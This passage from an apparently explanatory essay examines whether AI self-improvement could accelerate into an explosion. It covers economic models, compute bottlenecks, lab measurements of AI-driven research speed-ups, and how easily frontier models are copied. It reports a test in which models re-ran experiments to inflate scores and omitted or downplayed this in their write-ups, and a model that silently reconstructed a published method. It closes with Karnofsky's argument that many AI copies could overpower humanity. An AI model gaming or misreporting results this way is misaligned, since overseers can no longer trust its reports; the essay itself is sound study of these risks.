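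The margin is thin. In one estimate they cite, Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the returns to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean lower returns and therefore a higher threshold.

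Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain. They attribute the uncertainty to weak data and badly specified models, and want targeted experiments instead of further reanalysis of the same historical data. For now, the estimates are compatible with both self-improvement that speeds up and self-improvement that slows to a stop.

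### How long each round takes

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, and somebody or something has to build it into a new system before that system can find the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that whether a vertical asymptote is possible depends on it.

Suppose each round takes three months and squares A. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after three months, 10,000 after six and ten quadrillion after a year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but it has no vertical asymptote, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any rule of growth, as long as every round takes at least some fixed minimum time.

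An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink toward zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Even a fixed gain per round would produce an asymptote on this schedule, because there are infinitely many rounds. But if the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

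Ord doubts that generation times can get near zero. An AI system may need only seconds to rewrite the instructions and tools around a model, but it takes months to design a better way of training one, and decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the slower improvements stopped, the faster ones would probably run out of gains. Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote as the default form of an explosion. He finds it plausible that growth would climb from its present rate to a much higher one as AI took over the work, stay there for a while, and then level off.

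A minimum training time helps overseers only modestly. If each training cycle takes at least three months, they will face at most four new generations a year, and they can test each one before it helps to train the next. But the minimum doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last. If overseers need six months to understand a new system, they will have studied only two of the four generations after a year, unless they can delay the next cycle. Developers can also change a model's tools, or train it a little further, without waiting for a full cycle.

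Self-improvement could be dangerous even without an asymptote. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. Larger jumps between models would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also lists possible restrictions, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels.

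An explosion would be hard to recognise from its early stages. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern could continue forever without a vertical asymptote, even though many people would take it as the start of runaway growth. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next.

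### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A standard formula for combining two inputs, giving them equal weight, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is research output, K is compute for experiments, and L is labour, whether human or AI. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is −1, the inputs are poor substitutes and the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows.

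| Labour | Output if ρ = −1 (poor substitutes) | Output if ρ = 0.5 (good substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

If AI researchers are poor substitutes for the other things research needs, even an unlimited number of them would only double the output, much as adding cooks would not get much more bread out of one oven.

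Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for an explosion with fixed compute. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 and 2 in the two columns. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

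To estimate σ, they looked at how four AI companies responded to prices. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are good substitutes. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58. By this estimate, limited compute would not stop an explosion.

Researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger AI models, so Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

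The two estimates use the same history but different prices. One uses the price of compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as you would expect if compute can replace labour. The other uses the price of an experiment on the largest models, which grew so quickly that this price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as you would expect if they could not do without them. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI research needs large experiments or just compute.

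The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is fragile too, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute in another way.

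People who expect an explosion reply that clever researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. AI researchers surveyed for the scenario *AI 2027* expected to be only about 40% slower with a tenth of their compute. Davidson and Houlden add that companies can't run more experiments at the largest scale than they used to, because their largest models have grown along with their compute. Progress has continued nonetheless. This is a good reply to the claim that progress requires ever more large experiments, but it doesn't show that a much larger workforce could make good use of the same number of them.

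New ideas may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If compute stopped growing, AI might discover excellent methods that made little difference at the available scale.

AI companies don't plan to hold compute fixed. Better AI brings in revenue or investment, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this larger loop could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, though they expect it to be slower. It also gives people more opportunities to intervene, because a government can count data centres and refuse permission for new ones much more easily than it can ban an idea. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects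 in the United States.

### Friction inside the loop

People could be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a large set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, but that labour eventually has to wait for people to finish their tasks. Self-improvement can then keep accelerating only if AI also becomes able to do more of those tasks. This is a version of the niche argument applied to AI laboratories, where people keep their niche only as long as there is at least one necessary task that AI cannot do.

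The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects some of the conditions for runaway self-improvement to stay out of reach for years. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that AI is becoming central to building AI. But he thinks a runaway loop needs three things: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, making progress look more linear than exponential.

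Lambert's first reason is that AI is good at improving one measurable quantity, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. They have to gain the last few per cent of performance on one task without making the model worse at others. In his view, their main assets are intuition and the ability to manage complexity. He recalls that when he was a doctoral student, people were very excited about software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job.

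Lambert also expects diminishing returns to running many agents at once. One researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and a few can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Similar agents also tend to propose similar solutions. He appeals to Amdahl's law, which limits how much a computer can gain from working in parallel. If 10% of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can make the job more than ten times as fast.

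The third source of friction is politics within companies. Research leaders decide who gets expensive compute, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let AI systems experiment on their own with billions of dollars' worth of it. He considers the effect on progress fairly small, but this friction may be the most relevant one for control, because people decide what the AI may use. This friction would disappear if those leaders began to approve every request.

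The models already include some of this friction, since a λ below 1 means that parallel workers get in each other's way. Faster thinking also avoids part of the problem. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, 30 times as many researchers make software improve 2.8 times as fast, but researchers who think 30 times as fast improve it 5.5 times as fast. Lambert's examples mostly concern people managing agents. He predicts that agents will soon have the same trouble managing one another, but future agents may be better managers.

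Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines friction and delay in a single model. Gain is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. Some of that gain is lost, for instance because people have to review the work or because a change fails its tests. Hardening is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Burtsev divides the remaining gain by the hardening to get a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease.

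Suppose that an improvement makes later research 6% more productive, after losses, but also makes further progress 4% harder. The reproduction number is the ratio of the two, 1.5, so the effect grows from one cycle to the next. If the gain were only 2%, the number would be 0.5 and the effect would fade. Extra money or compute can speed up progress in this model without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress does not prove that the number is above 1. The length of a cycle also limits growth. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by at most half every six months, however much a company spends.

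Runaway growth can be temporary. As the remaining ideas get harder, the reproduction number falls below 1 again, unless a new approach opens up more room for improvement. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number rises above 1 but falls back well before AI reaches human level. Even so, human-level AI arrives after 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. In the most extreme scenario, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less than six months, compared with 72 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different possibilities, so these numbers are not forecasts.

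His model also raises a problem for containing self-improvement by watching one company at a time. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.6 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2.

### No agreed measure of intelligence

All of these models need a number for how good an AI system is, and nobody agrees on what that number should measure. Most economists avoid the problem by using efficiency. Ord points out that their models therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He thinks the result may still be a useful lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

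Even if people agree on how to rank AI systems from worst to best, whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. But every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds.

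A vertical asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of measure, since a quantity that grows without limit also does so on a logarithmic scale. But one measure can become infinite while another barely changes. If a system stops making mistakes at some task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, although its score has only risen to 100%. Ord argues that a popular measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of tasks that AI can complete, could become infinite for a system that did those tasks perfectly but still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

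Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to start with narrow abilities, such as writing software and proving theorems, where a computer can check the result. Medicine, management and politics provide much slower and less reliable feedback. Such an acceleration would be close to Conitzer's first outcome, in which AI stays largely inside computers. The acceleration could still spread further if the narrow systems discovered, say, how to learn new skills from very few examples.

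Davidson and Houlden convert any gain in ability into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful for research. This makes sense for estimating the speed of progress, but it leaves out whether people can understand the system, which matters for control. A million more copies of a system that people understand would mainly leave overseers short of time, and they could hire help or use trusted software to check the work. If the same measured gain came from a system whose reasoning nobody could follow, extra time would help them little.

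## How much AI research AI already does

Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2026, AI companies and outsiders tried to measure this, and their results seem to conflict. Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. AI agents beat skilled researchers at some research tasks and achieve almost nothing at others.

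### Code, polls and unaided tasks

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay on self-improving AI that Conitzer quotes. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

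In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

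A randomised trial would be more reliable than a poll. Researchers would let chance decide which tasks developers may use AI for, then compare how long the tasks take. METR tried to run such a trial, but reported in February 2026 that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Since the polls probably overestimate the speed-up, its true size could be anywhere in a wide range between their figures and the trial's.

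The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report of November 18, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents needed no human intervention to finish 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at.

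The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching over a training run. They failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and Anthropic likewise uses Claude to judge how often Claude succeeds.

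OpenAI's researchers value the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

Anthropic has since published a measure meant to cover all its AI research and development. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

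### From more code to faster progress

An engineer can produce eight times as much code without making AI improve eight times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research the extra code represents. If each line is as useful as one written before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

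The assumption is doubtful. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each day coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. Eight times as much useful code would be possible only if coding had filled at least seven-eighths of the day. Otherwise, much of the new code must be longer than necessary or serve less valuable projects. Similarly, one reader said in the discussion of Kwa's note that agents let their team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

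It is therefore better to measure progress itself. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

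METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and at 1.9 times with it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the scores come from well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track real-world ability.

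Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The company's public statement had also been more reassuring than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had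 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

AI progress has also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers started training models to reason through a problem before answering. Models could do very little research then. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR's comparison period also starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. Still, the earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace without AI doing the research. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025 too.

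The other companies' figures give less support to a doubling. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), found from the charts in OpenAI's November report that code per contributor had grown about eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The commenter argued that if AI were really causing Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should be seeing a large one too. The number of experiments may be limited by the supply of chips, which agents can't increase by writing code. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

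Google DeepMind's results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may count any use of AI in building AI as self-improvement. The measured trend is better evidence than an interview remark, though it would not yet show a change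 that had only just begun.

### Fixed scores and open questions

Agents do best at research when a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

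Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to cut the time it takes to train a small language model, leaves less room because people have already worked hard on it. In July 2026, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs, it spent more than $10,000 on agents. Its "expenditure horizon", which compares the returns on agents with the returns on human effort, was between $0 and $3,000. The company tests are also small. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* points out that Anthropic's test runs on ordinary processors and OpenAI's uses one AI chip for less than a day. Prime Intellect let 18 models work on the speedrun for up to eight days, with eight chips for each run.

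Agents can also do well on an open research problem if someone has supplied a way to score the results. In one Anthropic experiment, agents investigated whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap a method closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

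*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI examined whether an agent could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had been trained on the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

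On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for that the figure was 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best. Suppose a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points from luck. The best of 20 runs will score almost 54 on average, even though the method hasn't improved. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. People had to check everything by hand, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

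Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so agents have trouble getting good ideas to work, not just coming up with them.

Some research has no score, so experts have to judge whether the result is any good. In July 2026, Kirgis and co-authors gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not yet made their work public. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which presents these two cases, argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Two cases are a very small sample, and both predate the latest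 models. But in November, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence arises because some research tasks can be scored more reliably than others. When the score is reliable, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep only the ones that help. This works well for speeding up code. When the score is noisy, the same approach picks out changes that scored well by luck, and when a person has to judge the work, it produces unconvincing papers. AI research includes both kinds of work, so agents can write most of a company's code while the company's progress speeds up much less.

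### A better product or a better improver

A self-improving system may get better at its job without getting better at improving itself. If an agent spends a month rewriting its own instructions and then solves 70% of a set of problems, up from 50%, it may have found improvements at a constant rate all month. Self-improvement would speed up only if the agent had also become better at finding them.

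Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often researchers test for this. In October 2026 they examined 114 studies of AI systems that improve themselves or other AI systems. In 90 of these, the researchers described their work as recursive self-improvement, and Chen and colleagues recorded what evidence those researchers offered.

| Evidence | Share of the 90 studies |
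|---|---|
| Some test of the final system beyond the tasks used to develop it | 90% |
| A test on tasks that played no part in choosing among versions | 60% |
| A check of two or more complete reruns of the loop | 22% |

Without reruns, nobody can tell a dependable process from a lucky run. The system's own measure of success can also mislead. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

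Researchers can run a swap test to find out whether the improver has got better. They give its earlier and later versions the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test.

METR's study of Anthropic has the same limitation. It shows that the company's models have been improving faster, but the staff, compute and methods all changed along with Claude between the earlier and later periods. Epoch's test could come closer to a swap test, because it can give every new model the same problem and chip time. But it needs a new problem whenever the models have learned the answer to the last one.

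### Whether people will go on choosing the questions

Researchers use the word "taste" for a good sense of what is worth studying, which findings are reliable and when to give up on an idea. According to Anthropic, people still have an advantage in taste. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents produced in OpenAI's September report, which fits that view. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last.

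Anthropic tried to measure one part of taste, choosing what to do next. It found 129 moments in records of research sessions from early 2026 where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

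This doesn't show that Claude chooses better than researchers do, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and almost any sensible alternative would have looked good. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because each model took the same kind of test. But the rise covers only five months, and the judge was also a Claude model.

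Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) is a better test, because it compares AI with experts' best work instead of their mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. On average, Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. By this measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

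*TasteVal* and Epoch's test from the same month measure different skills, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In *TasteVal*, the models were given the question, and the coding agent carried out the experiments. Epoch's agents had to come up with a method, get it to work and judge honestly whether it had worked. The tests also used different models. Together they suggest that AI is already very good at choosing experiments to answer a given question, but much less reliable at finding a new method and judging it. Neither test measures how well AI chooses the question.

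In the more cautious of Anthropic's two readings of the evidence, Claude never develops good taste in choosing research directions. Progress would still speed up, because setting directions takes only a single-digit percentage of the work and agents could do the rest. If the share is 5%, Amdahl's law limits research to 20 times its current speed. The limit is lower for now because people also have to check results, and Anthropic's engineers already produce more code than people can comfortably review. If setting directions and checking results together take up 20% of the work, research can go at most five times as fast.

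The bolder reading is that research taste is another ability AI will acquire in time, just as it learned to explain jokes. Anthropic points out that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It admits that a great researcher's judgement may require something that more compute and data can't provide, though it thinks progress is unlikely to stall. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

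The bolder reading looks more likely to be right about decisions within a project, because models have improved quickly wherever anyone has measured them. There is hardly any evidence either way about choosing which projects to pursue. It can take years to find out whether a problem was worth working on, so neither companies nor outsiders can quickly train or test this skill.

Even if people keep choosing the research directions, they may understand less of the resulting work. A researcher who goes from running one project to directing 20 can give each only a twentieth of the attention. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company could keep people in charge of those decisions even if AI became better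 at making them, but research that could otherwise continue without people would then have to wait for each decision.

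## How easy human-level AI is to build and copy

OpenAI's leaders can pause only their own research, so how much a pause would help depends on how easily others could build or copy the same system. That means how easy it is to invent human-level AI, to repeat the invention once somebody has shown that it works, to copy the finished model, and to run many copies at once. At the end of 2026, the most advanced AI is hard to invent, less hard to repeat, trivial to copy once its developer publishes it, and expensive to run in large numbers.

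### Inventing it first

Very few companies compete to build the most capable models. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

These companies may need less compute than outsiders assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for three months. It would cost about $140 million, which hundreds of companies could afford.

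But that sum pays for only one successful run by people who already know what to do. It leaves out their salaries, their failed runs and the experiments that taught them how. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His "most" also allows for exceptions. In the comments on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that Anthropic's next large model will need about 15 times that.

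The chips are also concentrated in a few places. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $23 million in a year and $4 million in two. Other estimates put the yearly gain at threefold or tenfold, which would bring the cost in two years to about $16 million or $1.4 million.

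Small developers may save less than this, since many new methods work best in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a method that makes a very large run four times as efficient but a small one only 1.1 times as efficient. Leading companies also use each new method to build better AI, so falling costs mostly help the developers who follow them.

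### Repeating it a few months later

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has been short for years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024.

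Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's own index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the lag on secret tests is probably more accurate.

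The leading companies also have better models than the ones they have released. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Claude models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier in private.

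These lags show that large, well-funded companies can catch up within a year, but not that a university or a criminal gang could. A short lag also wouldn't guarantee a small gap in ability. If self-improvement squeezed four years of progress into one, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, a competitor three months behind would lack progress that used to take a year.

### Copying it and running it

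Moonshot published Kimi's trained parameters on November 4. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) puts the total at 3 trillion. At one byte each, they fit on an ordinary hard drive and take about seven hours to download over a fast home connection. Whoever has the file doesn't need Moonshot's researchers, data or training chips. Closed models are harder to copy because their developers keep the parameters on their own servers, so someone would have to steal or leak them.

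Developers cannot take back a model they have published, and users can remove its safeguards, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot therefore tried to weaken the model itself. The company measured and reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Even so, AISI found that Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, at attacking three simulated networks.

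A copied model still needs chips to run. Kimi would fill the memory of roughly ten to twenty high-end AI chips, though those chips can serve many users at once. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model writes, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). At that price, an agent writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost $43 a day, or about $16,000 a year, plus a charge for the text it reads. This is affordable for one agent, but a million of them would cost about $16 billion a year.

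### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky used a calculation to argue that AI could overpower humanity without ever becoming much cleverer than people.

1. Suppose it takes 10^30 operations to train the first human-level system, and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy.
2. The computers that trained it can then run copies for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds in total, which is about 300 million years.
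3. Whoever trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

That many copies would equal more than a thousand times Google's workforce, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions.

Kaplan's disclosure lowers the estimate to about 32,000 copies running for a year, assuming 10^26 operations for training and the same amount of computation to run each copy. A system that takes less computation to train is easier to build, but the computers needed to train it can run fewer copies. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy still looks about right. Nesov guesses that some recent Claude models use 450 billion parameters for each token, which at 50 tokens a second works out to about half that figure.

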